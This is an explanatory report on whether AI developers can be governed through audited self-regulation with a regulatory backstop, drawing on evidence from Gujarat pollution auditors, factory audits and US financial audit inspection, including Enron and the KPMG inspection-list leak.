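# Regulator capacity and third-party audits of AI: can self-regulation with a regulatory backstop work?

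## What audited self-regulation is and what it needs to work

Under audited self-regulation, companies write or apply many of their own rules, an outside body checks whether they follow them, and a public agency can step in when that fails. The agency's power to step in is the regulatory backstop. American regulators have used versions of this system for stock exchanges, medical laboratories and the marketing of farm produce. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that many lawmakers and policy researchers now want similar outside checks for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

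Audited self-regulation is attractive because it lets an agency use the industry's knowledge without having to trust the industry's claims. But an auditor whom the company pays may go easy on it, and an agency too weak to regulate may also be too weak to step in.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on how to work, formally defined audited self-regulation in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994). Under this definition, Congress or an agency delegates implementing and enforcing the law to a private self-regulatory organisation, and the agency keeps "powers of independent action and review". In most AI plans, each company writes its own rules and a private auditor roughly takes the place of the industry's self-regulatory organisation.

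ACUS also surveyed the programmes that existed at the time. The effective ones typically had an organised, expert industry with a motive to comply, clear rules that a checker could apply objectively, and an agency with enough expertise to audit the programme. Every programme that the government had ended or never put into effect lacked at least one of these. A survey can't prove that these conditions made the programmes effective, but the last one poses a problem for AI, because the usual reason for handing checking to private parties is that the agency lacks the expertise.

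### What the regulator lacks

Regulators start with less information than AI companies, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that details of training data, training methods and safety tests are either trade secrets or known only to insiders. Hiring experts only partly solves the problem, because experts without access to a company's records still have to guess.

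Government offices that oversee AI also struggle to hire. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on the largest models. In autumn 2025 it was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A Pentagon office with a much narrower task, overseeing the military's own use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

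Part of the shortage comes from hiring rules, which governments can change. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, wanted to hire people who are among the most heavily recruited in their fields, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which polices fair hiring in the British civil service, let the institute recruit a small number of them outside the normal open competition.

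Technology also changes faster than law, which lawyers call the pacing problem. In Thomas's example, a rulebook that fitted GPT-3 would have needed heavy revision for GPT-4. Legislators who can't keep up tend to stretch old statutes to cover new products. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the result to the shortcuts that programmers leave in code, which make every later change harder.

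Private auditors are not clearly better equipped than regulators. Irwin found too few people with the right skills to staff a strong auditing regime, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Outsourcing the checks to private firms, which pay better, shifts the shortage of skilled people to those firms without ending it.

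In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed case for private auditing, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, but that a purely private system would decay into "compliance theater". They want private bodies to carry out the audits while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed a market in licensed private regulators, call the two dangers a "technical deficit" when government regulates alone and a "democratic deficit" when industry does.

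### From self-regulation to government approval

Audited self-regulation is one of the lighter forms of regulation. These forms differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and how much the state does before anything goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The company | The company | Nothing beyond general law |
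| Audited self-regulation | Mostly the company | A private auditor | Penalises or intervenes when the rest fails |
| Supervised industry body | The industry body, with agency approval | The industry body | Can amend the rules and enforce them itself |
| Licensed private verifiers | The state sets goals or standards | Private bodies with a state licence | Grants and withdraws licences |
| Direct government approval | The agency | The agency | Decides before the product goes on sale |

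Frontier AI began at the top of this table. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Fortune that companies were "figuring out the norms of this kind of thing on their own" and that nobody was forcing them to bring in outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Medicines are at the bottom. The United States began requiring approval before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

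Real laws combine features from more than one row of the table. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described one such hybrid, "enforced self-regulation", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority enforces them if the company doesn't. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes close to this model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a document on how they will assess and limit severe risks, and the state can fine them for breaking it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) sum up this approach in the title *Trust but Verify*. But SB 53 doesn't require the state to ratify the framework, so a company can publish a weak one and keep to it.

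### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite gave the best-known explanation of why a company would cooperate with a regulator that mostly just talks to it. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most of the work happens, inspectors try to persuade. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence or shuts the plant for a time, and at the tip revokes the licence for good. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

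The moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the tip. Suppose a broadcasting regulator's only penalty is to take a television station off the air. It will almost never do that, because the punishment is out of proportion to nearly every offence. The station knows this, so the threat does little to deter it. A series of smaller penalties that increase in steps is credible at each step. It also removes the gain from stalling, because penalties and inspections increase while a company drags out negotiations.

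A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The state offers self-regulation first and warns that if the industry abuses it, the state will move to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that self-regulation becomes less likely if the state gives up its harshest options. On this view, light regulation depends on a strong regulator, so a government is mistaken to choose self-regulation because its agency is weak.

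The evidence for this is only suggestive. A study that sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law found a group that Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns". These agencies could take over a bank or halt an oil rig, but hardly ever did. The theory predicts this restraint, but it would also appear if the agencies were timid or captured, meaning they had come to serve the companies they oversaw. These explanations can be distinguished only by looking at what an agency did when a company resisted. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, has since come to regard flexible listening as more fundamental to the approach than the pyramid.

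The pyramid rests on tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which the regulator cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats, and forgives when the cheating stops. The regulator therefore responds only after each cheater has done some harm. That is bearable when the harm is a leaking pipe or an understaffed nursing home. Thomas argues, however, that the worst harms from AI may be irreversible, in which case the regulator needs a measure it can use before the harm occurs, such as holding back a release.

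### What an auditor can be asked to check

"The company passed its audit" can mean very different things. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. Both differ from a product test, which examines what a particular AI system does.

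A company can pass the first kind of check and fail the second badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The criteria are strict for such a young field, and the scores measure what the documents contain, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Still, a framework combining the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

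The frameworks' wording makes even a plain compliance review difficult. Most of the companies had hedged important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and an auditor can hardly find a company in breach of a promise to consider something. Many frameworks therefore fail ACUS's condition that rules be clear and objective. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had since published fuller versions, but judged that these still had "weak teeth".

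Product tests have the opposite weakness, because an accurate result can still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds the flagship product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier model, perhaps an internal tool with wider permissions. A result can also become outdated within days, since a developer may loosen a filter or give the system a new tool without changing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. As of February 2026, even the simplest check was mostly missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that there were no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks.

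### When compliance pays

A little arithmetic shows what an audit can and can't do for a regulator. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that somebody detects a breach, q the chance that the regulator punishes a breach it knows about, and F the fine. A company that weighs only money complies when

C < p × q × F

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million, and a company that skips it has a one-in-five chance of being detected and, if detected, an even chance of facing enforcement. The company would pay a tenth of the fine on average (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), so the fine has to exceed $200 million before compliance is cheaper. An honest audit that raises p, the chance of detection, to 0.6 lowers that threshold to about $67 million, while a dishonest audit leaves both unchanged. The table adds two more cases with the same $20 million cost.

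| Situation | p | q | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.2 | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Honest audit | 0.6 | 0.5 | about $67 million |
| Dishonest audit | 0.2 | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Dishonest audit, and inspectors relax because of it | 0.1 | 0.5 | $400 million |
| Honest audit, but the regulator seldom acts | 0.6 | 0.1 | about $333 million |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows show the main lesson. A false clean report can be worse than no report if it leads the agency to look elsewhere. An excellent auditor with a passive regulator may also deter less than no auditor with a regulator who acts half the time, because auditing raises p but not q.

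There are reasons to expect q to be low. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no system of oversight can prevent every failure, which makes it hard for regulators to justify harsh penalties for an isolated one. Many agencies are also lenient with companies that followed official guidance. In theory, a regulator could compensate with a bigger F. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows in a formal model that detection and punishment can substitute for each other as long as their product stays the same. But the broadcasting example suggests that past some point the regulator won't dare to impose a larger penalty, so q falls as F rises.

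The effect of all this depends on the size of the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to India's data-protection law, with a fine of 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion) and a compliance cost of 10 crore. Once it adds a reputational loss of 100 crore, a chance of about 3% of being caught and punished is enough to make compliance worth the cost, but the enforcement board may not have the staff to reach even that. In California, the problem is more the size of the fine. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. At the odds in the honest-audit row, a company would have to risk about 67 separate maximum fines before a $20 million safety measure paid for itself.

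Companies also weigh publicity, lawsuits and competition. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues, in discussing data-protection authorities, that bad publicity may hurt a rich firm more than a fine. A public audit report causes that harm even if the regulator never acts, while a report that only the board sees may not. Lawsuits add to the expected cost of a breach, though Thomas doubts that they do so for catastrophes, since a developer that would be bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how much more it would owe. Competition discourages compliance because part of C is delay, and releasing a model a few months late can lose a developer customers and investors.

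Professional norms are the hardest item to quantify. In Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, managers often agreed to expensive improvements when the legal risk of refusing was close to zero, explaining that it was the law or that the inspector was right about the residents. Some of this was surely show for the inspector. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought enough of it was sincere to warn regulators against punishing first, because people who see themselves as responsible resent it and stop cooperating voluntarily. They were equally firm that persuasion alone invites exploitation by companies that do decide the way the formula assumes.

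### Four questions for any such arrangement

Whether a given scheme works turns on four questions.

1. Who sets the standard? A company that writes its own can make compliance cheap by promising little, and the most honest auditor in the world will then certify very little.
2. Who picks and pays the checker? Under an auditee-pays arrangement the company does both, and an auditor who fears losing the client has a reason not to find things.
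3. Who checks the checker? Unless somebody repeats a sample of the auditor's work, outsiders can't tell a clean company from a lenient report.
4. Can the regulator act, and does it? The first half is a matter of legal powers, staff, money and access to information. The second half shows only in the record of what the agency did when a company broke the rules.

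## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomised trial of who pays the auditor

Most evidence about lenient auditors comes from scandals, which can't show how common leniency is or whether a different arrangement would have prevented it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who picked, paid and checked the auditors at about half of a group of industrial plants, selected at random, and left the system unchanged at the rest.

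### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to monitor. The court required each plant with high pollution potential to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution from the chimney and the drain, and reported to the plant and the board once a year.

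The scheme's formal safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

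Nobody involved trusted the audit reports. The board considered them too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use these private auditors. In the 2009 and 2010 audit years, new rules applied to 233 of them (the treatment plants) and the old rules applied to the other 240 (the control plants). The new rules had four parts.

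1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a modest profit.
3. **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen.
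4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at some control plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

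### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. The legal limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% as above it. In the repeat measurements, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

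Some of this gap could have arisen even if auditors were honest, because they booked their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters harder that day, while the colleges arrived unannounced. But advance notice would hardly explain why auditors also reported too few very low readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very clean plant. If so, auditors were inventing readings even for plants that met the limit.

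Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At treatment plants, 39% of particle readings still fell in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives were different, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at treatment plants than at control plants.

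### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real. The team belongs to the research network J-PAL, whose popular summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. That suggests a broader improvement than the article found.

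The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, and the board's enforcement probably explains why. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. In terms of the earlier formula, honest audits raised the chance of detection everywhere, but only the worst polluters also faced a high chance of serious punishment.

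The experiment tested better auditors under a regulator that already took action against plants. In the year before the study, the board cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the plants that later filed audits.

Even this board got only about 70% of the plants in the treatment group to submit an audit each year, though the official penalty for not submitting one was closure. The reform couldn't improve reporting on plants that never let an auditor in.

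Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of plants' cleanup spending includes only equipment.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The experiment changed who paid the auditor, who picked the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, because the sample of 473 plants was too small to test each one separately. So although the experiment is often described as a test of who pays the auditor, it can't isolate the effect of that change.

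They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor paid more but not subject to repeat checks could keep the extra money and still invent readings. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. And an auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still have to skip measurements.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the control group after a surprise check at one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a recheck matters by itself. The evidence for central payment alone is weaker still, because central payment was introduced together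 with random assignment, a higher fee and repeat checks.

### More inspections, little less pollution

A regulator could also skip the private auditors and send out more of its own inspectors. The same team tested this in Gujarat at the same time and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

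Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on suspected offenders. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers built a mathematical model of this behaviour and used the experiment to estimate its key quantities. In the model, inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

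The inspectors therefore knew something useful about which plants to visit, and a rule forcing them to spread their visits evenly would have wasted that knowledge. Choosing plants to inspect at random was a poor method for the same reason, although assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one.

But the board still had poor information about pollution, and the model predicts that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information. A regulator with too few inspectors has the most to gain from these audits, provided it keeps enough expertise to decide where to send the inspectors it has.

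### Evidence from factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands face a similar problem when they hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a respected labour standard that forbids such conditions.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

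| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more company course | About 0.14 more |
| The longest-serving team member had more years at the company | More, but by less with each extra year |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

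The team's gender mattered about as much as who paid. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.

These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Nobody checked the real number of violations, so a shorter list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a better-run factory. The brands usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested they didn't base the decision on suppliers' behaviour, but Short and colleagues couldn't rule out other hidden differences.

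The 8% and Gujarat's 80% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, the factory study comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, and the modest difference it found is a reason to doubt that changing who pays would be enough by itself. The study also complicates the usual advice to rely on experienced auditors, because auditors with more experience in the job listed more violations, while those who already knew a particular factory listed fewer there.

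### What makes a smokestack easy to audit

A smokestack emits a definite amount of pollution, which a second team can measure again with the same equipment, and the law sets a limit on the reading. The researchers needed both the repeat measurement and the legal limit to show that auditors were lying and to pay them for accuracy.

Much of what an AI auditor would check is harder to verify than a pollution reading. A second team can rerun a test on a model if the developer keeps that version available, but no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate, and two honest experts may disagree about it. Paying auditors more when they match a second opinion could then reward them for guessing what the second expert will think.

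Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and each visit took a day. The engineering colleges that did the rechecks had the right skills and never competed for these plants' business. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, as Irwin found, and they might need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues raise the same difficulty for company accounts, where the client also usually pays, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also warn that the people who recheck the work might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily be too short to reveal.

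### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat kept part of the reform. The board's leaders approved random assignment, set fees and on-site rechecks in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, didn't approve the changes until 2015. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the board then introduced random assignment and set fees but still hadn't started the rechecks in 2019. Its officials looked over the audit reports themselves. A former official said that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the rechecks.

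In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors that adopt random assignment too.

| | Old system | Experiment | Gujarat after the reform | National rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Random draw | Random draw by software | Random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The plant, at a fixed fee | Left to government guidelines |
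| Who repeats the measurements | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No one, as of 2019 | An agency monitors auditors, with no set rate of rechecks |

Nobody has tested the version that Gujarat adopted. By the researchers' reasoning, it is open to side payments, because a plant can still bribe the auditor the software picks, and no one goes back to repeat the measurements. The national rules are also ambiguous, because they require random assignment but list company-commissioned audits among an auditor's duties.

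The rules describe private audits as a supplement to government inspection, but the government may have too few inspectors for audits to be only a supplement. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. The boards often have to rely on other authorities to close a plant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, who used to chair the board in the state of Bihar, told Mongabay India that auditors can report violations but the pollution authorities must still act on them. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those most at risk of losing their power supply, so honest audits may achieve much less in a state where the board can't get a plant's power cut off.

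## Company accounts and credit ratings: private checkers paid by those they check

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, whereas American law has required outside audits of listed companies' accounts since the 1930s, and the companies have always paid for them. In 2002, after a run of accounting frauds, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors but left companies paying them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

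### What a financial audit checks and why companies buy one

A company's managers write its accounts. An outside audit firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to affect an investor's decision.

The auditor begins by working out where a big error is most likely. At a software company this might be revenue, because managers can book a three-year contract as if all the money had already come in. The auditor then tests the company's own controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve each contract before it enters the books. If the controls work, the auditor can examine fewer transactions. The auditor compares invoices with contracts and delivery records for a sample of sales, and may write to customers to confirm what they owe. Other figures are estimates, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will fail to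 repay, and the auditor has to judge whether the assumptions behind them are reasonable. A clean opinion doesn't guarantee that the accounts are right, because samples can miss errors and managers can forge documents.

Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange hired auditors before Congress made audits compulsory. Investors pay less for shares, and lenders charge more, when they can't trust a company's figures, so an honest company gains from having a credible outsider confirm them. This is the best reason to think that audits can work when the audited company pays. A clean opinion is worth buying only from an auditor known to deny one to some clients, but each company would prefer that the auditor be lenient in its own case.

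### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff, audited the energy trading company Enron. Enron used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debt out of its accounts and to book profits on deals that were in effect with itself. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. It went bankrupt the next month.

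Andersen had seen some of the danger by February 2001, when its senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They kept Enron, whose fees could reach $100 million a year, according to a memo of the meeting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. The total was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But Enron was an enormous account for the partner who ran the audit and for the Houston office.

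Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

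At the time, the accounting profession largely regulated itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, revealed that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, almost unanimously. The Act partly fixed several of the weaknesses that Enron had exposed.

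| Weakness | What the Act did | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees gave auditors more to lose | Barred auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and designing accounting systems, to companies they audit | Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's board approves |
| Auditors grew close to their clients | Made the lead partner hand over after five years | The same firm can stay for decades |
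| Managers hired the auditor | Gave the job to an audit committee of independent directors | The company still chooses and pays |
| Audit firms reviewed each other | Created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing rules, inspect firms and punish them | The SEC appoints the board and controls its budget |

The five-year limit fits what Short and colleagues found in factories, where auditors who had visited before recorded fewer violations. But a new partner from the same firm still has a reason to keep the client.

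Listed companies and stockbrokers pay most of the PCAOB's budget through a fee, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for money. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Unlike most American regulators, it must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits listed companies.

### What inspectors find

The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. At the Big Four, which audit companies making up about 80% of the American stock market by value, the share rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The table shows how the share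 changed after that at each firm, using results from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). BDO and Grant Thornton are the next two largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
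| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Small firms generally do worse. In 2024, the PCAOB expected a rate of 39% across all inspected firms, and 61% among those it inspects every three years that don't belong to a global network.

A deficiency means that the auditor didn't check enough, though the company's accounts may still be right. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors faulted three of 64 audits. In one, which involved revenue at a consumer goods company, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record sales in some business units, so it hadn't done enough to know whether those prices were correct. The inspection didn't lead any of the three companies to correct its accounts, or Deloitte to change its opinion on them.

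PCAOB inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts were right, because they have no direct access to its managers or books and see only the auditor's files and what the company has published. Their inspections are closer to checking whether the first auditor kept proper records than to the Gujarat rechecks, which measured the smokestacks again.

The rates aren't representative of all audits either. The inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random, then examined only part of each. The PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable between years or firms. The part of each report on weaknesses in how the firm manages quality stays secret if the firm fixes them within a year. This gives firms a reason to cooperate, but it also hides from investors the problems most likely to affect many audits.

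### Does inspection make audits better?

All American firms that audit listed companies are subject to inspection, so researchers have no uninspected domestic group to compare them with. They have found two ways around this problem.

Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, but some governments, including China's for many years, refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries open to inspection with auditors in closed ones. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which makes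 it less likely that the open countries simply had better auditors. The difference also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator.

The other approach uses the inspectors' written criticisms. *Sarbanes-Oxley* requires auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on the company's financial controls as well as its accounts. The share of negative opinions on controls fell between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of controls. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested whether an audit firm that drew more criticism then became stricter, compared with its own earlier behaviour and with the trend at other firms.

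In a 2015 draft covering company reports for 2010 to 2013, DeFond and Lennox estimated that moving from a lightly criticised audit firm (the 10th percentile) to a heavily criticised one (the 90th) raised the chance of a negative opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%. The negative opinions went disproportionately to clients whose accounts for the same period were wrong, which suggests that auditors weren't just protecting themselves by failing more clients indiscriminately. Audit fees also rose, as they would if auditors were doing more work.

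Neither study had random assignment, and earlier research had found little sign that inspection improved American audits. Auditors told interviewers that many deficiencies were only differences of professional judgement, which the PCAOB denies. Still, the two studies have different weaknesses and found effects in the same direction. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, report that when the PCAOB first inspected a foreign auditor, the auditor's work also improved for clients with no American listing. This suggests auditors changed their general habits rather than improving only the files that inspectors might open.

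Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements after inspections of the companies' auditors began, as one would expect if investors trusted the numbers more.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

All of this depends on auditors not knowing which audits the inspectors will inspect. In 2014, KPMG drew about twice as many criticisms in inspections as its competitors. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Contacts still at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG, later leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017.

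KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the audits chosen for inspection after the firm had signed its opinions, and revised the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had heard about the latest list reported it. KPMG dismissed those involved and paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC, in a case that also covered staff cheating on training exams.

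The auditors who moved between the two organisations were valuable to both because few people know how to audit a large bank. A similar shortage of experts would make it hard to ban such moves in AI. The Act has a cooling-off rule, but it applies to auditors who go to work for their clients.

Audit firms also run internal inspections, and audit teams can guess the schedule without a leak. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study published through the PCAOB, found that teams put extra work into the audits they expected the firm to inspect. After a good rating, they went back to their earlier level of effort.

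### The inspectors' position in 2025 and 2026

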